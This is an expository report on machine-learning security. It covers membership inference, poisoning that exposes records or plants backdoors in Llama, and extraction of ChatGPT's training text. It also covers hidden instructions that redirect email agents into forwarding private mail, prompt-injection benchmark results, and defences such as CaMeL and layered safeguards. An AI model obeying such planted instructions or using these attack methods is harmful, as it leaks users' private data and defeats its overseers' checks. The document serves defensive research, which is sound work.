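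Membership inference exploits these differences. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model is unusually confident about it. A correct guess can be harmful by itself, since learning that someone's record was in a medical trial may reveal their diagnosis. When testers use equal numbers of training and other records, they often report the attacker's advantage as 2 × (accuracy − 0.5), which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

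### Training against hostile inputs

Adversarial training is a defence against inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. It looks for weights θ that solve

min_θ (1/|D|) Σ_{(x,y)∈D} max_{‖δ‖≤ε} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)

D is the training set, which contains |D| examples, each with an input x and a correct label y. The change δ to the input can be anything up to size ε, and the loss ℓ grows as the model's answer gets further from y. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change allowed for each example, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss under those changes. The model thus learns to give the right answer everywhere in a small neighbourhood around each training example, but the formula does not require it to do so around examples it has never seen.

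That difference is visible from outside the model. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six versions of this defence on three sets of images, including CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The table compares an ordinary CIFAR10 model with one trained to resist changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 in each colour value.

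| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 100% | 99.99% |
| Accuracy on new images | 95.01% | 87.25% |
| Accuracy on altered training images | 0% | 96.08% |
| Accuracy on altered new images | 0% | 46.61% |
| Best membership inference accuracy | 57.43% | 75.67% |

The attacker's advantage rose from 0.15 to 0.51. Most of this increase follows from the third and fourth rows. An attacker could alter an image and guess that it was in the training data whenever the model still classified it correctly. These guesses would be correct for 96.08% of training images and 53.39% of new ones, or 74.7% overall, very close to the best result the team measured.

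Inference accuracy also rose with the share of training images to which Song and colleagues applied the adversarial loss. It was 57% with none of the images, 67% with half, 72% with three quarters and 76% with all of them. Accuracy rose, too, as they trained the model to resist larger changes. Both trends make it much more likely that the defence itself caused the leak.

The one exception was on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where three of the six defences lowered inference accuracy from 57% to between 51% and 53%. These three guarantee a limit on the damage that any small change can do. But the models trained with them had learned their own training images poorly, with accuracies of 75% to 90%. When the team used one of these defences to train a model on a fifth of CIFAR10, which the model could fit well, inference accuracy rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%. The privacy loss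 seems to occur when the defence works on the training data but doesn't fully carry over to new data.

These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the team chose the confidence threshold that worked best. They also show a trade-off rather than a failure that spreads, since improving the model's behaviour made its training data less private.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

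An attacker who can add to the training data may be able to learn what else is in it. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) set this up as a membership inference game much like the one Villa and colleagues use to define confidentiality, except that the attacker can add poisoned records before training. The attacker then has to guess from the trained model's answers whether a target record was in the training data.

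The attacker needs the target's presence in the training data to make as much difference to the model as possible. Planting correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would then fit the target well whether or not the target itself was included. If a model labels a picture by a majority vote among the five most similar training pictures, poisoned pictures can leave that vote so evenly balanced that the target, if present, decides it. Mislabelled copies have a similar effect on neural networks by turning the correctly labelled original into an outlier.

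Poisoning the training data can help an attacker find out whether a model trained on a particular picture. For one picture of a ship, models were at least 99.98% confident in the correct label before poisoning, whether or not they had trained on it, so their confidence did not reveal which ones had. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies to the training data, confidence in the correct label was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had trained on the original and at most 2.4% for those that had not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore indicated that a model had trained on the original.

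Tramèr and colleagues trained 128 models, each on a random half of CIFAR10, and tested whether an attacker could tell which of 250 target pictures were in a model's training data. The attacker could wrongly identify only 0.1% of absent pictures as present. This is a stricter test than average accuracy because it shows whether an attacker can be confident about particular people. The attack identified 7% of the targets that were present without poisoning, and 59% when eight mislabelled copies of each target were added to the training data. Attacking all 250 pictures together took up to 4,000 mislabelled copies and cut the models' accuracy from 92% to 88%, which a developer might notice, but a smaller run with 50 targets gave similar results.

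Poisoning did the most harm to the records that had been safest. Four mislabelled copies raised the attack's success rate from 0.1% to 43% for the 5% of pictures that were hardest to identify, but made little difference for the 5% that were easiest. A company that audits a model trained on clean data may therefore badly underestimate how much privacy its users would lose if somebody tampered with that data.

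An attacker who supplies half the training data, such as one of two hospitals that train a model together, can poison that half to weaken the privacy of all the other party's records at once. Without poisoning, an attacker who identified half of the other party's records also wrongly flagged 24% of records that were not in the training data. Poisoning reduced this error rate to 3%. Cryptographic methods that let the hospitals train without showing each other their records would not prevent this attack, because the finished model leaks the information.

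The team also planted random six-digit secrets in the training text of small versions of the language model GPT-2. An attacker who influenced the text before a secret and added 64 poisoned passages needed a median of 230 guesses to find it, compared with 9,018 without poisoning.

In the three-part definition, tampering with training data and disclosing it are both failures of information security. The experiment links two failures within one component, although the model's behaviour connects them.

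### Differential privacy

The natural remedy is to limit how much any one record can influence the model. Differential privacy does this with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set O of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

The probabilities come from the procedure's random choices. The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely any result can become when one record changes. (It is unrelated to the ε in adversarial training.) The small number δ allows for rare cases in which the limit fails. If δ is 0, an attacker who starts with even odds can correctly guess whether a record was in the training data with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8. Both guarantees are far weaker than encryption-grade secrecy, which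 a model cannot combine with accuracy according to the cats-and-dogs theorem.

The usual way to train such a model is DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent that caps each example's effect on the weights at every step and adds random noise. Its privacy guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD would prevent their targeted attack. They tested a simpler measure, a cap on each example's loss. A moderate cap weakened the targeted attack but not the one in which the attacker supplies half the data. A severe cap reduced the success of ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

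A limit on each record's influence might also protect the model's behaviour against poisoning. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, to classify 67,349 short texts. Some carried a trigger word meant to plant a backdoor. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Poisoned texts | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
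|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor at the smallest of these scales but had almost no effect at the largest, so testing at only one scale would have led to the wrong conclusion about the defence. The results differ because the guarantee covers one record at a time. For a group of k records, ε grows to kε, so the formal guarantee means little even for 67 records, and the protection observed at that scale was much stronger than the guarantee implies. A patient who contributes one record keeps the full guarantee however many poisoned records are in the data, but an attacker who contributes thousands of records can still change the model's behaviour.

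Differential privacy also reduced accuracy, by up to 2 percentage points for ε = 8 and 7.6 for ε = 1. A filter called ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, held the backdoor's success rate to about 8% or less at every scale and reduced accuracy by roughly 2 points, but it provides no privacy guarantee.

### Training text hidden in a chatbot

A language model can memorise more literally, by reproducing passages of its training text word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to measure this. A passage is discoverably memorised if the model produces it when prompted with the text that precedes it in the training data. It is extractably memorised if an attacker without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it.

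The team counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, about 38 words. They checked the outputs of models with secret training data against nine terabytes of text from public datasets. When they prompted open models with random scraps of Wikipedia, between 0.03% and 1.4% of the output consisted of such matches. The figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, was only 0.02%, which made it look like one of the most private models available.

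Researchers found that a simple repetitive task could make the chatbot abandon its usual style and produce unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. The task raised the rate of copying about 150-fold. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, 16.9% contained memorised ones.

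In another test, the team prompted the chatbot with the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A closely related OpenAI model, trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations, completed 75%. Training the model as a chatbot had made it much less likely to output the memorised text but had left most of that text in the weights.

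Of the experiments here, this is the clearest case of a behavioural failure directly causing a confidentiality failure. No one had broken into OpenAI's servers or altered its data. It also shows how a behavioural test can mislead, since a privacy audit that used ordinary prompts would have missed almost all of the leakage. The checking method could confirm only text that was already on the public web, so it gives no direct count of leaked private documents, although there is no obvious reason why a model that repeats public pages would not also repeat private ones.

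OpenAI had 90 days to respond before publication, and the attack did not work on the other commercial models the team tried. In an updated study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) raised the count for ChatGPT to 27,171 passages. They also extracted 23 passages from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at a cost of $113. Developers have since blocked that attack, but the researchers warn that the general problem remains.

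The update adds a second attack that is harder to block. Customers could fine-tune ChatGPT through OpenAI's service, and a version fine-tuned to continue text instead of conversing reproduced training passages in more than 23% of attempts. It could also reconstruct chosen documents, such as particular news articles. Fine-tuning thus makes a chatbot more likely to recite its training data, much as it makes it less likely to refuse requests. *Production LLM Copyright Extraction*, an entry by the testing company Promptfoo, lists a later method for recovering long stretches of novels, which researchers tested on newer models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry summarises other people's work, so it is weaker evidence than the original experiments.

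### Predicting the side effects of a defence

Duddu and colleagues use the term "unintended interactions" for effects like the one Song's team found, in which a defence against one risk raises or lowers another. They propose that overfitting and memorisation are the common causes. The table gives some patterns from their survey of earlier studies.

| Defence | What it is meant to reduce | What tends to get worse |
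|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Errors on altered inputs | Membership inference, unequal accuracy across classes |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference, reconstruction of records | Errors on altered inputs, unequal accuracy across groups |
| Removing outliers from training data | Poisoning | Membership inference on the remaining records |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Discrimination | Membership inference, poisoning, errors on altered inputs |
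| Releasing explanations with outputs | Undetected discrimination | Membership inference, model extraction |

Some of these patterns have exceptions. For example, one study found that differentially private training can also make models resistant to altered inputs if the developer chooses the right settings.

The framework predicts interactions that nobody has studied from factors that affect overfitting or memorisation. These include the size of the training set, the number of rare cases in it, the number of attributes in each record, the model's capacity, and how differently the model treats training records and others. Another is how far training records lie from the decision boundary, the line where the model's answer changes. For each factor, the researcher checks whether it rises or falls as the defence takes effect, and whether the risk rises or falls as the factor increases. If the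 two directions match, the framework predicts that the defence increases the risk. For instance, differential privacy brings training records closer to the boundary, and attacks that alter inputs succeed more often when records are close to it. Both relationships are negative, so the framework predicts that differential privacy makes these attacks easier.

The factors often indicate opposite effects on risk. Adversarial training and membership inference have six factors in common, and in the framework's table four of them indicate a lower risk and two a higher one. The framework correctly predicts a higher risk because it treats one of those two, the difference between training records and other records, as dominant for attacks of this kind. That judgement is reasonable, but it is much easier to make when the result is already known.

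Duddu and colleagues therefore tested two new predictions, which they chose because they already had the necessary code. Both experiments used census records and models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

The team's first prediction was that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output. With ten attributes per record, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, while the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 attributes, there was no clear difference, which the team had also expected.

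The second prediction was that explanations, which show how much each attribute influenced an output, would reveal properties of the training data as a whole. In most of the tests, attackers who saw only explanations did better than chance at telling whether women made up half of the training records or some other share. When that other share was a tenth, attackers using one type of explanation achieved 48% accuracy on the smallest network and 70% on the largest, consistent with the prediction that capacity matters.

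The team also concluded that more attributes make this attack harder, because accuracy fell from 81% with 15 attributes to 66% with 25 and 50% with 35. But the 70% result does not fit that trend, because the number of weights reported for that network implies that it used all 42 attributes. The main prediction still holds, but the claimed effect of the number of attributes looks doubtful.

The framework identifies correlations and does not establish causes, a limitation stated in the paper. Checking it properly requires testing many combinations of attack and defence under the same conditions. AMULET is a software library designed for this. It covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness, and its common format lets researchers apply a defence against one risk and then measure the others.

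Waheed and colleagues used the framework to study whether adversarial training helps an attacker infer a person's race or sex from a model's outputs. Based on two factors in the framework, the risk was expected to fall, although a third factor might matter more. On census data, accuracy at guessing race rose from 58.6% to at most 60.6%. On photographs of faces it rose from about 67% to 72% at one setting, but the uncertainty was large and the model had not become very robust. The team could not tell whether there was any effect. Their result for model extraction was clearer. On harder image sets, copies of adversarially trained models agreed with the originals more often, but more of that agreement was on wrong answers.

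### From small classifiers to large language models

Most of these experiments used classifiers trained with many passes over a small dataset. A large language model usually learns from an enormous dataset and sees most of its text only a few times. According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), membership inference is therefore often ineffective against large pre-trained models, but fine-tuned models are much more vulnerable because their datasets are smaller and training often repeats them. The risk is probably greater, for example, for a company's email assistant fine-tuned on a few thousand customer letters than for language models in general.

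A model can memorise a lot of text even when membership inference against it works poorly. The average document may have almost no detectable effect on the model, while a minority, especially text that appears many times, can still be extracted word for word. Nasr and colleagues found that larger models generally produced more memorised text. Per billion tokens of output, Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion weights produced about 628,000 distinct memorised passages, and the version with 65 billion weights produced 2.9 million. Overfitting is a poorer guide to memorisation in language models than in classifiers, because a language model can have a small gap between training and test performance and still reproduce thousands of documents.

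*Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (2025) reports that regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage overfitting, reduces membership inference against traditional classifiers but is not enough to stop language models from memorising. Differential privacy usually protects both kinds of model. This fits its design, because it directly limits each record's influence.

Song's result is the least certain to transfer to chatbots. Training a chatbot to resist jailbreaks resembles adversarial training, so it might make the examples used in it easier to identify as training data. The chatbot experiments instead measured leaks of text memorised during pre-training, and later training made those leaks rarer under ordinary prompts. To settle the question, researchers would need to train the same language model with and without jailbreak resistance and run the same membership test on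 both versions.

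## Experiments on hidden instructions that redirect AI agents

A model can also leak information that it never saw in training. An email assistant reads its customer's private mail to do its job and can send what it reads to any email address. Someone who can steer the assistant's behaviour may therefore get the mail without a password or access to the company's servers.

### How an email becomes a command

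Suppose a customer asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and a stranger has sent one of the messages.

1. The stranger's message contains ordinary text and, hidden below it, an instruction to forward the last month's mail to an outside address.
2. The system fetches the mail and places it in the model's input, alongside the customer's request and the company's own instructions.
3. The model treats the stranger's sentence as a command and requests two tools, one that searches the mailbox and one that sends mail.
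4. The system confirms that the assistant may use both tools on this customer's behalf, and runs them.

An ordinary access check covers who is making a request, what operation they want and what it applies to. Here the account is genuine, the customer has allowed the assistant to read the mailbox, and sending mail is part of its job, so the check passes. To stop the leak, it would have to detect that the instruction to forward the mail and the destination address came from a stranger. Similarly, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits any outgoing email, an injected prompt can send sensitive data out in a plausible message.

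Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers largely solved by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs a customer's name as code. Language models lack that separation. Developers can mark where untrusted text starts and ends, but according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have consistently got around such markers.

Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds while working would make it much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues extend their GitLab example to an agent that, while summarising one issue, reads that it depends on another and sensibly decides to summarise both. The manuals that tell agents how to use their tools are also outside instructions. A helpful change of plan differs from an attack in where the instruction came from and how far it departs from the user's request.

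### What the benchmarks count

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, travel and office chat, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. It records three rates: how often the agent finishes its task without an attack, how often it finishes despite an attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. The second rate matters because an agent that stopped work whenever it read something odd would leak very little, but anyone could disable it by sending an email.

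Developers now cite the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark more than any other test. The security company Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several model developers. In a public competition, people tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or transferring money. Gray Swan then removed duplicates and kept the attacks that worked on several models. The July 2026 version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Its score is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts, usually 1, 10 or 15. The scores that developers publish do not include how often the agent still finished its user's task.

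Every successful attack in a test like this is a behavioural failure that has become a failure of information security or something equally serious. The attacker does not steal a password or change the agent's permissions.

### Results for Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and their successors

Developers publish their results in system cards, reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against it 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5.

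Bruce Schneier highlighted these results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader objected that the paper behind the impossibility claim was about jailbreaks, and that a model built to keep trusted and untrusted text apart might not have the same weakness.

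Gray Swan has since expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and about 1,800 attacks. The table combines results from Anthropic's two cards and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The second Anthropic card covers Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, July version | Same, September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
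| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The rates for Opus 5 and Sol rose mainly because the attacks changed, so a figure from one version is a poor guide to a figure from the other. Comparisons between companies are also rough. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special defences against injection, while the other companies' public services may have had their own. Models that contestants attacked directly in the competition tend to do worse, because the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic therefore leaves models that recent competitions had targeted out of its September card.

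The newer Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, uses longer business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark whose attacks have worked on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

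P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1%, the formula gives 14% after 15 attempts and 87% after 200. The next table compares the formula with measured rates. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and cover a test in which the model operated a computer through the screen.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured rate | Rate if independent |
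|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, and much lower when there are many attempts, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded on 7.5% of attempts in 63% of the scenarios and never succeeded in the other 37%. The average success rate would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Many other mixtures would fit these three numbers about as well, but any mixture pulls the average below the formula's prediction, because extra attempts add nothing in scenarios that have already been broken or cannot be broken.

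For a company, the success rate of a single attempt is therefore a poor measure of what a persistent attacker can do. A defence that lowers the rate from 4% to 2% by making every scenario harder only slows the attacker down, whereas one that does so by making half the scenarios unbreakable permanently protects the customers in those scenarios, at least against the attacks tested.

Independence also fails when many customers use the same model. Suppose a stranger sends one email to 1,000 inboxes, with a 0.2% chance of success at each. On average, two assistants will leak their customers' mail. If the outcomes are independent, there is an 86% chance of at least one leak, but a leak from hundreds of inboxes is practically impossible. If the email works on either every copy of the model or none, there is a 0.2% chance that all 1,000 inboxes leak. Real cases probably fall between these extremes,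 because the copies share the same weights but each reads a different mailbox.

### Attackers who learn

The formula also assumes that the 200th attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Real attackers improve, and a fixed list of old attacks cannot measure how much. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks by trying them on models. In the test for Opus 5's release, Shade first refined its attacks on earlier models in the same 40 coding scenarios, then made 200 attempts at each scenario against Opus 5. Only 0.56% of these attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

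Gray Swan then built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. In September, 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, with at least one success in each of the 40 scenarios. Probes that inspect incoming text for injected instructions reduced the rate to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model because Shade had trained on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker seldom knows the target so well and risks detection with each attempt. Even so, Opus 5 had looked almost immune in July, and the result changed because the attacker had improved.

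More capable models were not more resistant in these tests. The stronger attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5, a smaller model than Opus 5.

The result for Fable 5.1 is more relevant to whether the three components depend on each other. Anthropic uses a classifier to screen requests to this model for hacking help, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the ones it flags. Coding tasks often trigger the classifier, and in the stronger test about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through that model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to one. The safeguard against hacking misuse had apparently made users more vulnerable to hidden instructions by passing their work to a model that was easier to trick. The comparison was not controlled, however, because the classifier determined which requests went to Opus 4.8 and may have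 flagged those with the most effective attacks. On the IPI benchmark, the change of model made no clear difference.

A person can also find attacks that an automated tester misses. The "auto mode" in Anthropic's Claude Code, the default since August 2026, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack on a small sample and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time.

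Both results can be right. If 4% of scenarios like those in the commissioned test were breakable, a test of 72 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none, so finding none does not prove that the rate is below a few per cent. The larger problem is that Rehberger's attack was of a different kind. It set up the situation so that ordinary steps towards the user's goal led to the harm, without telling the model to do anything harmful.

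That also casts doubt on how independent the two layers are. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat each separately, because one examines incoming data and the other examines outgoing actions. But if the incoming text contains no suspicious command and the outgoing action looks like normal work, both layers may miss the attack for the same reason. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that auto mode's score of zero successes in 129 browser scenarios might mean the problem was solved for browsers. Rehberger's test was on a coding assistant and doesn't refute that score, but it is a good reason not to treat zero successes as proof of immunity.

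### Training the model to resist

One remedy is to train the model on attacks until it resists them, as adversarial training does with altered images. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it trained by self-play, where models improve by competing against each other. The model being trained must resist GPT-Red's planted instructions and still complete legitimate tasks.

In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, planted instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a figure also given in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Against GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 0.21%, about 18 times lower. The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks was proportionally much smaller, with the success rate within 15 attempts falling from 27.0% to 8.5%. If attempts were independent, these rates would correspond to 2.1% and 0.6% for a single attempt,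 an improvement of only about three and a half times. The tests differ in other ways too, but this gap would be expected if a model learns to resist the attacker it trained against better than attackers in general.

Training does not restrict how the agent plans, does not require anyone to write a policy, and benefits every product that uses the model. It can also help with harms that permissions cannot prevent, such as a planted sentence that makes a summary misleading.

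Training does not guarantee that a model will resist hidden instructions. A trained model resists with some probability, which depends on who is attacking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures, based on a long run of broken defences, that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

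### Limiting the agent whatever it believes

The other remedy is to design the system so that a model can do little harm when planted text fools it, as it sometimes will. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It separates control flow (the sequence of actions an agent takes) from data flow (the information passed between those actions).

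Suppose a customer writes, "Send the lease to my solicitor. Her address is somewhere in this morning's mail." *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) outlines the parts of CaMeL, which would handle this request roughly as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the customer's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch this morning's mail, find the solicitor's address in it, fetch the lease, send the lease to that address.
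2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. The privileged model never sees the mail.
3. When the program needs an address from the mail, the interpreter passes the messages to a "quarantined" model. This model can return an address but has no tools, so it cannot send or fetch anything.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. It labels the address as taken from incoming mail, and the lease as private to the customer and the solicitor.
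5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with the security policy. If the policy does not allow the lease to go to that address, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the customer.

If a stranger's message is among that morning's mail, the result depends on what the planted text tries to do.

| What the planted text tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Make the assistant forward a month of mail | Nothing, because the program has no such step and only the privileged model can write one |
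| Pass off the stranger's address as the solicitor's | The quarantined model may return the wrong address, but the interpreter checks it before sending |
| Put a false statement into a summary that the customer asked for | The false statement can reach the customer, because no forbidden action takes place |

The first row is guaranteed however persuasive the text is. The second depends on the policy, and the design does not cover the third. CaMeL is one application of the reference monitor, with labels that record where each value came from, information that an ordinary access check lacks.

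*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Debenedetti and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, since one model has to write and correct programs while another reads the data. For a company that pays by the token, the extra tokens could cost more than the additional failed tasks.

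These results show that a behavioural weakness becomes an information security weakness only because the usual agent design lets one model both read strangers' text and decide what to do with private data. If that model is fooled, it can leak anything it has permission to read. CaMeL separates the two tasks, which stops most of the leaks even though its quarantined model can be just as easy to fool.

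### Whether strict limits cost too much

A fixed plan suits tasks that the user can describe in advance, but not a request such as "deal with whatever is urgent in my inbox", where the assistant has to read the mail before it can know what to do. Letting the mail shape the plan would allow the assistant to handle such requests, but would also allow instructions hidden in the mail to redirect it. AgentDojo's tasks are mostly well defined, so the loss of seven percentage points may understate the loss in open-ended work.

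The design also needs tools with clear meanings. A policy can allow or block a request to send a certain file to a certain address, but many agents work by clicking and typing on a screen, and nobody can write a sensible rule about a click at a certain position. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents in 2026. Their planner writes a complete plan before the agent looks at the screen, with branches for what it might find there. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading undefended ones, a much larger drop than on AgentDojo. An attacker could also change what appeared on the screen to send the agent down the wrong branch of a valid plan.

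Christodorescu and colleagues describe another approach, called ceLLMate, for agents that use a web browser. It applies its rules to the messages the browser has to send to a website, whatever the agent clicks. These messages show much more plainly than the clicks what is happening, such as posting a comment or making a payment. ceLLMate needs information from the people who run each website, and predicting the right rules from a user's request is still an open problem.

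Policies are the other main difficulty. In the lease example, the interpreter cannot distinguish the solicitor's real address from a stranger's, because both arrive in the mail. It can block both, in which case the assistant fails at an easy task, or it can ask the customer. If it asks ten times a day, the customer may stop reading the questions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists people among the weak links that designers must plan for, because a user may misunderstand a permission request and approve something malicious.

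*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the language used for CaMeL's programs. This restricted form of Python still has features that make a program hard to analyse before it runs, such as variables whose type can change. A simpler language, with loops that must end and plain conditions, would allow stronger guarantees about where information can go, but it would probably make some tasks harder to express.

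Supporters of strict limits can reply that an agent needs them only in some situations. Anthropic notes that injection is especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. An assistant could plan freely while it reads public web pages without access to the mailbox, and switch to a fixed plan when it opens private mail. A company could also write careful policies only for a few actions, such as sending files outside the firm or paying money. That would protect less but require far fewer rules and questions.

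How many lost tasks are acceptable also depends on what the agent can access. An agent that writes restaurant suggestions can rely on training alone, since its worst failure is a poor recommendation. For an agent that can read a law firm's mail, losing one task in twelve may be justified if it stops nearly all attacks of a known kind, particularly when the stronger version of Shade could defeat a well-trained model in nine attempts out of ten.

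The two remedies also work together. With training, a model is fooled less often, so the interpreter has fewer bad requests to block and the customer has fewer questions to answer. The limits protect against attacks that the training did not prepare the model for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models reduce the burden on defenders but argues that security must not depend on them alone.

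## Tests of safeguards on deployed models

An interpreter like CaMeL's can stop an assistant from sending a lease to a stranger, but it can do little about a customer who asks how to make a nerve agent. The customer has a genuine account and permission to read the model's replies, so the harm comes from what a reply contains. To prevent it, a company has to judge the content of a huge number of conversations without turning away chemists and security engineers who ask similar questions for legitimate reasons.

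### The layers around a hosted model

Companies that run their own models can put several barriers between a customer and a dangerous answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025. The developers' tests could not rule out that these models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons.

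A dangerous request may have to get past all of the following:

1. Account checks: the company decides who may use the model, and may reserve some abilities for customers whose identity or employer it has verified.
2. An input classifier: this model reads the request and can block it before the main model answers.
3. Trained refusals: the main model may decline. Refusals count as behaviour rather than as a safeguard, but the attacker still has to get past them.
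4. An output classifier: this model reads the answer as the main model writes it, and can cut it off partway.
5. Monitoring and bans: the company looks for patterns across many requests and closes accounts that misuse the model.
6. Rapid repair: when somebody finds a jailbreak, the company adjusts the other layers to block it.

A company can fix a jailbreak only if it hears about it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report one. Even so, Gleave finds that companies dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not promise to act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, that tests models for many developers before release. Since the article appeared, Anthropic has opened a programme through which researchers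 can report jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking.

### Classifiers can be fooled too

Like the model it guards, a screening classifier learns from examples, so it can also make mistakes on inputs an attacker has chosen. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) makes a similar but more general argument. Many plans for controlling advanced AI use "helper" models to train or check a main model. If the helpers are easy to fool, these plans can fail even when the helpers do well on ordinary inputs.

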